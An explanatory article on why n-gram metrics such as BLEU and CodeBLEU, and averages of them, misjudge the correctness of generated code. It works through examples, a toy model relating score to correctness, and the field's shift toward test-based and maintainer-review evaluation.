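# Why n-gram scores, and averages of them, misjudge generated code

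## What n-gram scores and test results measure

A code generation model writes a program from a description of a task. To compare two models, researchers give both the same tasks and score the programs they write. One method measures how much text a program shares with a program known to be correct. The best-known score of this kind is BLEU, which was introduced in 2002 for machine translation and was for years the usual score for code. The other method runs the program on inputs with known answers and checks its output. A program can share most of its text with a correct one and still be wrong, or share very little and be right, so the choice of method can change which model looks better.

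A token is the smallest unit of a program's text, such as a name, number, operator or bracket. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. The line `total = total + price` has five tokens and four 2-grams, starting with `total =` and `= total`. The reference is the known correct program for a task, and the candidate is the model's program. A match-based metric scores a candidate by its resemblance to a reference, without running the code.

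### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues designed BLEU to score translations between human languages. It starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. With a plain count, a candidate that repeated one common token twenty times would have perfect 1-gram precision. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that an n-gram is counted at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. The clipped precision $p_n$ is the number of matches after clipping, divided by the number of n-grams in the candidate. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022), a study of six metrics for code, mistakenly uses the reference's n-grams in the denominator, which would turn precision into recall, the share of the reference that the candidate recovers.

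BLEU takes $p_1$ to $p_4$, forms their geometric mean (the fourth root of their product), and multiplies by a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min(1, \; e^{1 - r/c})$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the lengths of the reference and the candidate in tokens. The penalty is needed because precision alone favours short output. Without it, a model could score perfectly by writing only the few tokens most likely to match the reference. A candidate longer than the reference needs no extra penalty, because its surplus n-grams already lower the precision.

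Suppose the reference is `total = total + price * count`, seven tokens, and the candidate is `total = total + total`, five tokens.

| n | n-grams in the candidate | Matches after clipping | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

In the first row, clipping limits the matches for `total` to two, because the candidate contains it three times and the reference only twice. The four precisions multiply to 1/5, whose fourth root is 0.669. The brevity penalty is $e^{1-7/5}$, or 0.670. BLEU is the product of the root and the penalty, 0.448, which papers usually report as 44.8 on a scale from 0 to 100.

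That score is a sentence BLEU, computed for one candidate alone. Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for a whole test set. For each n, corpus BLEU divides the total matches across the set by the total n-grams, and it computes the brevity penalty from the total lengths. Suppose the test set has one more item, where the model wrote `count = count + 1` and matched the reference exactly. The two sentence scores are 44.8 and 100, with a mean of 72.4. The pooled precisions are 9/10, 7/8, 5/6 and 3/4, the brevity penalty for 10 tokens against 12 is 0.819, and corpus BLEU is 68.6. Papers do not always make clear whether they report corpus BLEU or the mean of the sentence scores.

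Sentence BLEU can also be zero for a candidate that matches most of the reference. If no 4-gram matches, $p_4$ is zero and so is the whole product. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of a seven-token reference and a candidate that differs only in the fourth token. Every 4-gram includes that token, so the score is 0. Smoothing methods avoid this, for instance by replacing a zero match count with a small positive number, but different methods give different sentence scores for the same pair of programs.

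### Why code researchers borrowed it, and what they changed

Grading every output of every new model version by hand is slow and expensive. BLEU takes almost no computation, and its designers had shown that it agreed well with human judgments of translations. According to *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020), it also sped up translation research by letting researchers train and tune their systems automatically. Some early code generators also used the same sequence-to-sequence networks as translators, with an English description as the source text and code as the target. Of the thirteen papers and systems from 2016 to 2022 that Evtikhiev and colleagues tabulate, ten reported BLEU, but they found hardly any study that had checked BLEU against human opinion on generated code.

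Ren and colleagues saw three differences between code and prose that BLEU leaves out. Programming languages have a small set of reserved keywords that matter more than other tokens, programs have a tree structure, and each instruction has one fixed meaning. Their CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts:

- ordinary BLEU;
- a 1-gram precision, with BLEU's brevity penalty, in which keywords such as `int` and `public` weigh five times as much as other tokens;
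- a syntax-tree match, the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate after a parser has turned both programs into trees (names sit on the leaves, and the comparison drops them);
- a data-flow match, which compares where each variable's value comes from, after renaming the variables in order of appearance.

Whoever computes CodeBLEU chooses the weights of its four parts. Ren and colleagues use 0.25 for each part in their worked examples, while Evtikhiev and colleagues use 0.1 for each of the two text parts and 0.4 each for syntax and data flow. CodeBLEU scores computed with different weights are not comparable.

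Other match-based metrics compare programs differently. ROUGE-L, from text summarisation, finds the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both programs in the same order, with gaps allowed, and combines the precision and recall of that match. In the example above, the sequence is `total = total +`, which covers 4 of the candidate's 5 tokens and 4 of the reference's 7, for a score of 66.7. ChrF compares runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and gives recall more weight than precision. Unlike BLEU, it does not depend on how a tool splits the code into tokens. METEOR, another translation metric, aligns single words, accepts word stems and synonyms as matches, and lowers the score when the matches are scattered.

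RUBY and CrystalBLEU are specific to code. RUBY compares graphs of the dependencies inside each program. If it cannot build the graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if it cannot build those either, it counts the token edits that separate the two texts. CrystalBLEU is BLEU without the n-grams that recur across unrelated programs, such as boilerplate syntax and common library calls. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) write in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that those n-grams inflate the overlap without indicating real similarity.

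All of these still need a reference, and none of them runs the candidate.

### Functional correctness

A program is functionally correct if it does what the task requires on every input the task allows, regardless of its style or readability. Most users care about this property first, but no general method can decide whether a program has it.

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it performs even a task as simple as returning 0 for every input. For any program P and input x, one can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x, and then returns 0. Q performs the task exactly when P eventually stops on x, so a checker for the task could also determine whether any program stops on any input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Henry Rice later generalised the result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have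 and others lack.

This rules out a single method for all programs, but people do prove particular programs correct. Such a proof needs a formal statement of what the program should do, and code benchmarks mostly state their tasks in ordinary language. Trying every input is also infeasible, except for very small tasks. A function of two 64-bit integers, for example, has $2^{128}$ possible inputs.

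Researchers therefore use tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A program usually counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its task, and a model's pass rate is the share of its programs that do. The average share of tests passed can be much higher. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 10,000 problems from programming websites and reported both figures. On the introductory problems, GPT-Neo 2.7B passed 14.7% of the test cases but passed every test on only 3.9% of the problems. When a model may make several attempts at a task, researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests.

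### How tests go wrong

A program can pass every test and still be wrong, and this can happen often when there are few tests. Problems in the APPS test split have 21.2 tests on average, but some have only two. Many of the problems with few tests come from competitions where the answer may be just "YES" or "NO", so a wrong program can pass by guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues read the GPT-Neo 2.7B programs that had passed problems with two or three tests. They found that 8 of the 12 programs that passed two-test problems were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three-test problems.

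The paper nevertheless reports a false positive rate below 1%, and both figures are right. The model truly solved 4 of the 890 problems that had two tests. On the other 886, a wrong program passed 8 times, so the chance of a wrong program passing was 0.9%. But 8 of the 12 programs that passed were wrong, because the model wrote so few correct programs that even rare lucky passes outnumbered them.

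With a strong model, true passes would instead far outnumber false ones. If a model solved 800 of the 890, and 0.9% of its wrong programs also passed, it would have about one false pass and 800 true ones. The real rate would probably be higher, since a strong model's wrong programs are likely to be nearly right and so harder for tests to catch. The hand check also covers only 18 programs from one model, so it is weak evidence of how often tests pass wrong programs elsewhere.

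Test quality got little attention in the years that followed. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey by Cao and colleagues, which found that 84.2% of 572 code benchmarks released between 2014 and 2025 did not consider test coverage, or how much of the code the tests run. HumanEval, the set of short Python tasks that OpenAI released in 2021, made test-based scoring common, but its first release had bugs in its tests, documentation and reference solutions. Faulty tests can fail a correct program or pass a wrong one.

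Stricter checking has found more wrong programs among those that pass tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects in which a model must change the project's code until the tests pass. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, mixed with human-written changes that the projects had merged, without knowing which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR scaled the models' acceptance rates by that figure.

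Even after this correction, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. Many of the objections concerned style or project conventions, which tests are not meant to measure. Others concerned core functionality, where the tests had missed bugs or a failure to resolve the issue. METR found little sign of tests rejecting valid fixes. Among 27 issues where maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they judged only one to be a valid fix. The study is limited because the models had a single attempt with no feedback, the maintainers reviewed without the projects' automated checks, and the newest model dates from late 2025.

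### How researchers score code models in 2026

Code generation researchers now generally prefer tests to n-gram scores. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Code Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, calls pass@k the standard automatic metric and describes BLEU and CodeBLEU as "increasingly marginalized".

 The tests are normally hidden, so that the model cannot see them while it works and cannot write code merely to satisfy them.

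The newest benchmarks add a second standard to tests. *FrontierCode 2.0*, which the coding company Cognition published in October 2026, measures whether a project's maintainer would merge the change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and grading criteria, drawing on projects they maintain and spending over 40 hours on each task. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria.

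Some of the criteria cover correctness that the prompt leaves implicit. If the prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a sibling part, a thorough solution fixes both. The previous version already combined hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model at launch, scored 45.5% on the new version, against 54.6% on the previous one. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the change the project adopted, partly because its reviews kept finding subtle faults in the originals. A match-based metric would have treated those originals as correct.

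Researchers still use match-based metrics mainly where tests are missing or would take too much work to run. Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor (2026), in *Green AI*, measured the energy use and accuracy of 25 models on code completion. They ran tests for small self-contained tasks. For predicting the next line inside a large project, they used exact match and edit similarity (how few character edits turn one text into the other), because running tests would have meant resolving dependencies and building whole software systems. They also argue that resemblance has some value of its own in that setting, since a completion should follow the project's naming conventions and a developer can often repair a line that is nearly right.

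Researchers also use similarity metrics to rank failures. Tests give the same result for a program with one misplaced bracket and for one that has nothing to do with the task. *PROBE* (2026), a code generation benchmark, describes similarity metrics as the tool for telling how close a failed attempt came, with CodeBLEU the most common. Evtikhiev and colleagues made the same argument in 2022, using a task to remove the `None` values from a dictionary. One failing program filtered the dictionary's entries but had an extra bracket, while the other just listed all the values. They added that small models may pass so few tests that a pass rate cannot separate them, and that every new language or domain needs its own hand-written test set before a pass rate can be computed.

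## How a wrong program gets a high score

BLEU pools all the n-grams in a program, so a wrong token lowers the score only by the share of n-grams that contain it. That share depends on the length of the program and not on what the token does, so a token that breaks the program lowers the score no more than one that leaves its behavior unchanged.

### One wrong token

Take a reference of L tokens and a candidate that copies it except for one wrong token, with at least three tokens on each side of the error. The two programs have the same length, so the brevity penalty is 1. A program of L tokens has L − n + 1 n-grams of length n, and the wrong token sits in n of them: one 1-gram, two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams. If none of these happens to match something elsewhere in the reference, the precision is

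$$p_n = \frac{L - 2n + 1}{L - n + 1}$$

In the product of the four precisions most factors cancel, which leaves

$$\text{BLEU} = \left[ \frac{(L-5)(L-7)}{L(L-2)} \right]^{1/4}$$

| Tokens in the program | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0/4 | 0 |
| 10 | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 65.8 |
| 20 | 19/20 | 17/19 | 15/18 | 13/17 | 85.8 |
| 50 | 49/50 | 47/49 | 45/48 | 43/47 | 94.8 |
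| 100 | 99/100 | 97/99 | 95/98 | 93/97 | 97.4 |

Every program in this table may be wrong. In longer programs, the error lowers the score by about 250/L points, where L is the program's length in tokens, because it breaks 2.5 n-grams on average across the four n-gram lengths. The same bug therefore lowers the score by about five points in a 50-token function and half that in a 100-token one.

Other one-token mistakes lower the score by about as much. A candidate that omits one token of a 50-token reference, such as a `not`, also scores 94.8, and one that adds a token scores 94.9. A wrong first or last token breaks only one n-gram of each length, so the score is 97.9.

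For a concrete case, take the function `bitcount` from QuixBugs, a benchmark of 40 small programs with a one-line defect each. The function should count the 1s in the binary form of a number. The correct version is:

```
def bitcount(n):
    count = 0
    while n:
        n &= n - 1
        count += 1
    return count
```

Each pass through the loop clears the lowest 1 bit of `n`, and the loop ends when `n` reaches zero. The defective version uses `^=` (exclusive or) instead of `&=` (and). Its `n` becomes 1 after at most two passes and stays there, so the function runs forever for every input above zero. Only one of the function's 22 tokens differs, and the defective version scores 87.3.

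A flipped comparison does the same kind of damage. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a test set built by changing single operators in HumanEval's solutions, for instance `!=` to `==`. *OctoPack* (2023) adds a bug by hand to each of HumanEval's 164 solutions, and 92 of these bugs are a wrong value, operator or variable, which usually means one changed token. Programmers make such mistakes too. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021) reports that use of the wrong variable accounts for 12.8 to 14.8% of the bugs in a corpus of simple bugs from real projects.

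Models also write wrong programs that get high BLEU scores. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (2022) introduced ODEX, a benchmark of short Python tasks with tests, and its appendix shows some answers from OpenAI's Codex models. One task asks for every match of a pattern in a string. The reference calls `re.findall`, but the model called `re.match`, which looks only at the start of the string. The rest of the answer was identical to the reference, so it scored 92.5. In another task, the model left one space out of a string it had to copy. That answer scored 100 because the tokenizer removed the space before BLEU compared the answer with the reference.

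Both of these answers are easy to repair, and a high score is a fair sign of that, but it doesn't indicate that the code works.

### A correct program with other names

Suppose a correct program of 50 tokens differs from the reference only in calling a variable `result` instead of `total`. The variable occurs six times, with at least three other tokens between consecutive uses, before the first use and after the last, so each use breaks as many n-grams as a separate error would. The precisions for 1-grams to 4-grams are 44/50, 37/49, 30/48 and 23/47, and BLEU is 67.1. The program that differs from the reference by one fatal token scores 94.8, and it would need six such errors to score as low as the correct one.

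Ren and colleagues give a real example of this in their argument for CodeBLEU. One function should return the mean of an array, but the candidate ends with `return x` where the reference has `return y`. The candidate is wrong on almost any input, yet its BLEU is 95.47, about what the formula gives for 57 tokens. Another candidate is correct and differs from its reference only in the name of a local variable. Its BLEU is 75.71 in their text but 68.14 in their figure caption, a discrepancy they don't explain. The correct function therefore scores about 20 or 27 points below the wrong one, depending on which figure is used.

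CodeBLEU partly fixes this. Its syntax-tree and data-flow parts ignore names, so the correct function gets 100 on both, and its total rises to 88.04 (83.97 in the caption). But the wrong function also gets 100 for syntax. With equal weights for the four parts, its total would fall below 88 only if its data-flow score were below about 60. Ren and colleagues do not report that score, though a single changed return statement alters few of the links between variables. In a function with ten such links, breaking one would still leave a score of 90.

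Differences in names are also the easiest to fix. The same task usually has solutions with different structures, and renaming can't make them match. One ODEX task is to double every value in a dictionary. The reference calls the dictionary's `update` method once, while the model wrote a correct two-line loop that scored 4.8. When asked to decode a short string, a model wrote only the decoded result, `'JKL'`, which passes the tests but had a BLEU of 0.6.

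N-gram scores can also rank a wrong program above a correct one when the wrong program's structure is closer to the reference. *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) gives a Java example in which the reference returns the position of an object in a list. One candidate returns only whether the object is there, in a loop that follows the reference almost word for word. The other returns the correct position but counts through the list with an index. BLEU and CrystalBLEU both score the wrong candidate higher, even though CrystalBLEU leaves out the 500 most common n-grams.

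### A snippet that has nothing to do with the task

A program can get a high BLEU score without attempting the task. Evtikhiev and colleagues give an example from CoNaLa, a set of one-line Python tasks from the question site Stack Overflow. The task is to concatenate the strings in the list `['a', 'b', 'c']`, which a correct answer does with `join`. A weak baseline model wrote `set(['a','b','b'])`, which builds a set instead of concatenating the strings and also miscopies the list. This answer got a BLEU score of 48.09.

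If we count every punctuation mark as a token, the snippet has 16 tokens, of which 14 match. Twelve of those are brackets, quotation marks and commas, and the other two are the letters `a` and `b`. The 1- to 4-gram precisions are 14/16, 12/15, 10/14 and 8/13, and their geometric mean is 0.745. A brevity penalty of 0.646 lowers the score to 48. That penalty corresponds to a reference of 23 tokens, which is the length of the `join` call if its empty string is in triple quotes. The score changes little if each quoted string is one token, as in Python: the same snippet scores 47.6 against a `join` call with an ordinary empty string.

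A program can score roughly 48 by copying the punctuation around a short list, so that score doesn't mean the program is halfway to correct.

### A toy model of score and correctness

A simple model shows what shape to expect when one plots correctness against score. Suppose a code generator gets each token right with probability q, independently of the other tokens, and always writes a program as long as the reference. An n-gram matches only if all n of its tokens are right, so $p_n$ is about $q^n$. Then

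$$\text{BLEU} \approx (q \cdot q^2 \cdot q^3 \cdot q^4)^{1/4} = q^{2.5}$$

Suppose also that the program works only if every token is right, which has probability $q^L$. Since q is about BLEU to the power 0.4,

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx \text{BLEU}^{\,0.4L}$$

with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1. For 50 tokens the exponent is 20, and a curve with an exponent of 20 stays near zero for most of its length and then shoots up.

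| BLEU | Correct, 20 tokens | Correct, 50 tokens | Correct, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 17% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| 90 | 43% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 95 | 66% | 36% | 13% |
| 99 | 92% | 82% | 67% |

These numbers illustrate how the share of correct programs changes with BLEU and are not estimates for any real system. In the 50-token column, raising BLEU from 90 to 95 triples the share of correct programs, while raising it from 50 to 55 adds almost none. The generator needs a BLEU of 96.6 to get half its programs right.

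The formula describes a generator's whole output, not a single program. In the toy world, any program that scores below 100 is wrong. If a generator's BLEU is 95 and its programs are 50 tokens long, about 36% of them match the reference perfectly. The other 64% are all wrong but still average about 92.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, applied the same arithmetic to "emergent abilities", skills that small language models seem to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly have. They pointed out that most claims of such abilities rely on all-or-nothing metrics. If each token of an L-token answer is right with probability p, the chance of an exact match is about $p^L$, which can rise sharply while p rises gradually. The expected number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), changes smoothly.

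"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports results for the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match accuracy rose sharply with model size, but token edit distance, which counts the edits needed to reach the right answer, improved gradually on the same outputs. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as it would if each token had the same independent chance of being correct.

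In the toy model, BLEU behaves like edit distance and correctness like exact match. As q goes from 0.90 to 0.98, BLEU for a 50-token program rises from 77 to 95, while correctness rises from 0.5% to 36%. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is a good reason to doubt that the jump in correctness alone shows that the generator has suddenly learned to program.

But the smooth metric is not necessarily the better measure of what people want from the generator. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that in arithmetic, edit distance rewards answers that look similar over answers that are right. The objection is at least as strong for code, because one wrong operator makes `bitcount` useless to the person running it, even though the other 21 tokens are correct.

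### Where the toy model is wrong

The model assumes that errors are independent, but they are not. Schaeffer and colleagues concede this in a footnote. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) tested three language models on eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and list reversal, with about 200,000 prompts. They report that the formula $(1-r)^L$ fits the results badly. In the formula they propose instead, accuracy stays close to 100% for short tasks and then falls as a power of the length, which is slower than exponential decay. They attribute this to small errors in the model's attention mechanism that add up over the text until they cross a threshold, so the errors at different positions are related. None of their tasks involves writing a program, so this is evidence about code only by analogy.

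In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) make two points against the independence formula. First, tokens are not equally hard, because a small share, perhaps 5 to 10%, account for most of the risk and the rest are nearly certain. Second, errors cluster, because after one wrong choice a model tends to continue in a way that fits it. Both are plausible for code, where an early wrong variable or library call shapes the lines after it. However, their paper combines results from other studies, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark.

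Unequal difficulty among tokens hardly changes the relation between score and correctness on its own. Suppose five tokens in a 50-token program each have a 20% chance of error and the rest have none. The expected number of errors is one, the same as if every token had a 2% chance of error. The chance of a perfect program is 33% in the uneven case and 36% in the even one, at nearly the same BLEU.

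How errors cluster matters much more. If ten 50-token programs each contain one wrong token, the mean BLEU is 94.8 and no program is correct. If all ten errors instead form one run in the middle of a single program, that program scores 76 and the other nine are perfect. The mean is then 97.6 and 90% of the programs are correct, whereas the toy formula gives 62%. So if errors cluster, more programs are correct at a given score than the table above suggests.

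The assumption that every token is essential also fails. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) deleted, copied and swapped random statements or machine instructions in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of the changes had no effect on the test results. If the same held for single wrong tokens, the share of correct 50-token programs would be 52% instead of 36% at a BLEU of 95, and 27% instead of 12% at a BLEU of 90.

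That number is borrowed and may well be too high. A random edit to a large program can change code that the tests never run (although Schulte and colleagues found only a limited relation to test coverage), whereas a short function has little such code. Still, some one-token changes are harmless. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* reports that some HumanEval solutions still passed their tests after an operator change. On inspection, some of these were still correct, and for others the tests were too weak to show the fault.

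The last assumption, that only a copy of the reference can be right, is false because different programs can be equivalent. The toy model can't account for the correct loop that scored 4.8, because a 50-token program in that model would have essentially no chance of getting that score. Even a trivial reordering can leave the result unchanged, as with the two recursive calls in a quicksort, which Schulte and colleagues mention can come in either order.

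All of these failures except unequal difficulty make the real relation flatter than the toy curve, with more correct programs at low and middling scores. The relation is still not a straight line, and no particular score is a sign of correctness, because programs with one-token bugs still score near the top.

### The score-to-correctness curve

Right and wrong programs can get the same score, so a score can at best give the probability that a program is correct. The score-to-correctness curve shows this probability for each score. It can be estimated by taking many programs with known test results, grouping them by score, and computing the share of each group that passes.

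*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Codex and HumanEval, compared the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect samples for the same task. The two distributions overlapped considerably, so no cutoff would have separated them, and a score could at most indicate the probability that a sample was correct.

The curve also depends on who wrote the programs. Let π be the share of a model's programs that are correct, and let $f_{\text{right}}(s)$ and $f_{\text{wrong}}(s)$ be how often its right and wrong programs get the score s. Then

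$$P(\text{correct} \mid s) = \frac{\pi \, f_{\text{right}}(s)}{\pi \, f_{\text{right}}(s) + (1-\pi) \, f_{\text{wrong}}(s)}$$

Suppose a BLEU score of 60 is twice as common among correct programs as among incorrect ones. If a model gets 10% of its programs right, a program with that score has an 18% probability of being correct. If the model gets 80% right, the probability is 89%. So no single curve can convert BLEU scores into probabilities of correctness for every model. The curve also changes with program length, the tokenizer and the style of the references.

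Evtikhiev and colleagues used the CoNaLa snippet to point out that nobody has shown the relation between score and quality to be linear. If it is not linear, the average score of a test set does not translate into an average quality.

### Why more references help only in part

Comparing each candidate with several correct programs helps with the low scores of unusual but correct solutions, since the `update` call and the loop could both be references, but covering every correct solution would take too many programs. A function with four local names and ten sensible choices for each has 10,000 versions that differ only in naming, even with the same structure. Chen and colleagues consider this the more fundamental defect of match-based metrics, which cannot cover the large and complex space of equivalent programs.

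Extra references do nothing about wrong programs with high scores, and they can make the problem worse. BLEU in its original form accepts an n-gram if it occurs in any of the references. Suppose two references for summing a list are the same except for a name:

```
total = 0                s = 0
for x in xs:             for x in xs:
    total += x               s += x
return total             return s
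```

A candidate that starts with `total = 0`, adds with `s += x` and ends with `return total` fails on any non-empty list because `s` has no starting value. Yet all its n-grams up to length 4 occur in one reference or the other, and its BLEU is 100. With only one reference, it would score 76.1 or 82.4, depending on which one is used.

Scoring the candidate against each reference separately and keeping the best result avoids this mixing, but a wrong program still benefits from whichever solution it resembles most. Hendrycks and colleagues scored programs this way on APPS, which has an average of about 23 human solutions per problem. GPT-Neo 2.7B's BLEU score rose from 27.1 on introductory problems to 29.1 on interview problems and 29.3 on competition problems, while the share of problems it solved fell from 3.9% to 0.57% and then to zero.

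## What averaging does to the scores

Researchers run a model on a few hundred tasks and reduce the scores to one number, usually a mean. Evtikhiev and colleagues made up two models to show what information this can lose. Every program from model A has a BLEU of 50 and is about as good as the irrelevant `set` snippet from the previous section. Model B writes a perfect program for half of its tasks, scoring 100, and scores zero on the other half. Both models have a mean of 50, although only model B ever gives its user a perfect program.

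The example supports their objection to averaging scores that may not rise linearly with quality. The objection is based on a general fact about averages and curves, so it also applies to test results.

### The mean of a curve and the curve at the mean

Write f(s) for the value of the score-to-correctness curve at the score s. If a model's programs score $s_1$ to $s_N$, its expected pass rate is

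$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(s_i)$$

Someone who knows only the mean score $\bar{s}$ can at best look up $f(\bar{s})$. If $f$ is a straight line, this equals the mean of the individual $f(s)$ values for any set of scores. Otherwise the two usually differ, and Jensen's inequality gives the direction. The mean of the values is at least $f(\bar{s})$ when the curve bends upward and at most $f(\bar{s})$ when it bends downward. With two scores on an upward-bending curve, for instance, the average of their values is the height of the midpoint of the straight line joining the two points, which lies above the curve.

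The toy curve for 50-token programs, $f(s) = s^{20}$, where $s$ is BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1, bends upward steeply. It applies only to groups of programs, so each row below divides a test set into groups by the model's BLEU on them.

| BLEU on the test set | Mean | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| 90 on all tasks | 90 | 12% |
| 95 on half, 85 on half | 90 | 20% |
| 100 on half, 80 on half | 90 | 51% |
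| 100 on nine tenths, 0 on one tenth | 90 | 90% |
| 95 on all tasks | 95 | 36% |

When the mean score is 90, anywhere from 12% to 90% of the programs could be correct. These are the limits for this curve because it bends upward from 0 to 1 and so never rises above the diagonal. For a mean of 50, the limits are about one correct program in a million and one in two, as with models A and B. The mean can also rank two models in the wrong order. The model that scores 95 on every task has a mean five points higher than the model that scores 100 on half the tasks and 80 on the other half, but it gets fewer programs right.

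The real relation is flatter than the toy curve. With the earlier allowance for harmless errors, based on Schulte and colleagues' random edits, the model that always scores 90 gets 27% of its programs right, and the model that scores either 100 or 80 gets 53%. The gap shrinks from 39 points to 26. Where the real curve bends downward, the more even model would get more programs right. So the argument shows only that the mean can't settle which model is better, not that uneven models are always better than their means suggest.

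In principle, this is easy to fix by converting each score into a probability with the curve and then averaging the probabilities. But estimating the curve requires running tests on many of the model's programs, and those tests already give the pass rate.

### What if near-misses are cheap to fix?

A developer who can repair a nearly correct program in a minute may prefer model A. To such a developer, the first half of the way to a correct program could be worth more than the second half, so that value rises more slowly as the score increases. If a program's value is the square root of its score, every program from model A is worth $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, while model B's programs are worth 1 and 0, an average of 0.50. Model A has the higher average because Jensen's inequality reverses for a curve that bends downward.

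Failing programs still have some value. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, cite a finding that programmers rated 42% of the code that failed its tests as valuable. They also let models debug their own failed HumanEval programs over several rounds. Codestral 22B solved 58.5% of the tasks at the first attempt and 89.0% after debugging, and CodeLlama 7B went from 21.3% to 45.1%. Most models lost 60 to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts, so most successful repairs came early.

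These results support the objection only in part. The models in that experiment repaired programs using feedback from running them, and nobody sorted the failures by BLEU, so the experiment does not show that failures with high scores are easier to repair than those with low scores. The square root also overvalues low-scoring code. It gives the `set` snippet a value of about 0.7, although anyone who needed the strings joined would discard it and start again.

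A more plausible rule might give a program no value below a score of 80, because rewriting it is faster than fixing it, and then increase its value in a straight line to 1 at a score of 100. Under this rule, model A's programs are worth nothing and model B's are worth 0.5 on average. The model that scores 90 everywhere ties with the one that scores 100 and 80, also at 0.5. Which model is better therefore depends on what a near-miss is worth to the user. Unless value rises in a straight line over the whole range of scores, one needs the individual scores to compare the models.

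### Two models with the same scores

Even the complete list of scores may not be enough to determine how many tasks a model solves, because the curve differs between models and between sets of tasks. Consider a test set in which half the reference programs have 20 tokens and the other half have 100. Model C has a BLEU of 95 on the short tasks and 85 on the long ones, while model D has 85 on the short tasks and 95 on the long ones. Their score distributions are identical, and so are their means. But under the toy curves for the two lengths, model C solves 66% of the short tasks and almost none of the long ones, or 33% overall. Model D solves 27% of the short tasks and 13% of the long ones, or 20% overall.

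On APPS, the curve relating BLEU to pass rate shifts between sets of tasks. GPT-Neo 2.7B's BLEU rose from the introductory to the competition problems, while its pass rate fell to zero. A researcher who drew the curve from the introductory problems and applied it to the harder ones would have predicted an improvement. Averaging over all three levels combines scores that mean different things, and here using the wrong curve causes more error than the curve's shape does.

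### Corpus BLEU is not a mean

Because corpus BLEU pools the n-gram counts, the "average" BLEU of a model is often no average of its programs' scores.

Suppose half of a set of 7-token programs are perfect and the other half have one wrong token in the middle. The perfect programs have a sentence BLEU of 100 and the faulty ones 0, so the mean is 50. For each pair of one perfect and one faulty program, the pooled precisions are 13/14, 10/12, 7/10 and 4/8, and their geometric mean gives a corpus BLEU of 72.1. The pass rate is 50%, which equals the mean sentence BLEU here because every sentence score is 0 or 100.

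Corpus BLEU also depends on how the faulty half fails. If the model writes nothing on those tasks, the pooled precisions are perfect, but the output is half as long as the references, so the brevity penalty is $e^{-1}$.

| What the model writes on the failing half | Mean sentence BLEU | Corpus BLEU | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 36.8 | 50% |
| Seven tokens that match nothing | 50 | 50.0 | 50% |
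| The reference with a wrong middle token | 50 | 72.1 | 50% |

A reader who sees 72.1 and 36.8 in a results table is unlikely to guess that the two models solve the same number of tasks. One could still argue that the third model should get the highest score, since its failures are near-misses.

*Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2001) deliberately pools the counts, which weights each sentence's precision by its number of words instead of weighting all sentences equally. It also computes the brevity penalty over the whole corpus, because averaging a separate penalty for each sentence would punish small deviations in short sentences harshly. On large blocks of text, the choice between pooling and averaging made little difference. When 500 sentences were split into 20 blocks of 25, the mean score over the blocks was within about 0.3 points of the score for the whole set for each of five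 translators (three machines and two humans). Blocks of 25 sentences are large enough to smooth out zeros like those in the 7-token programs.

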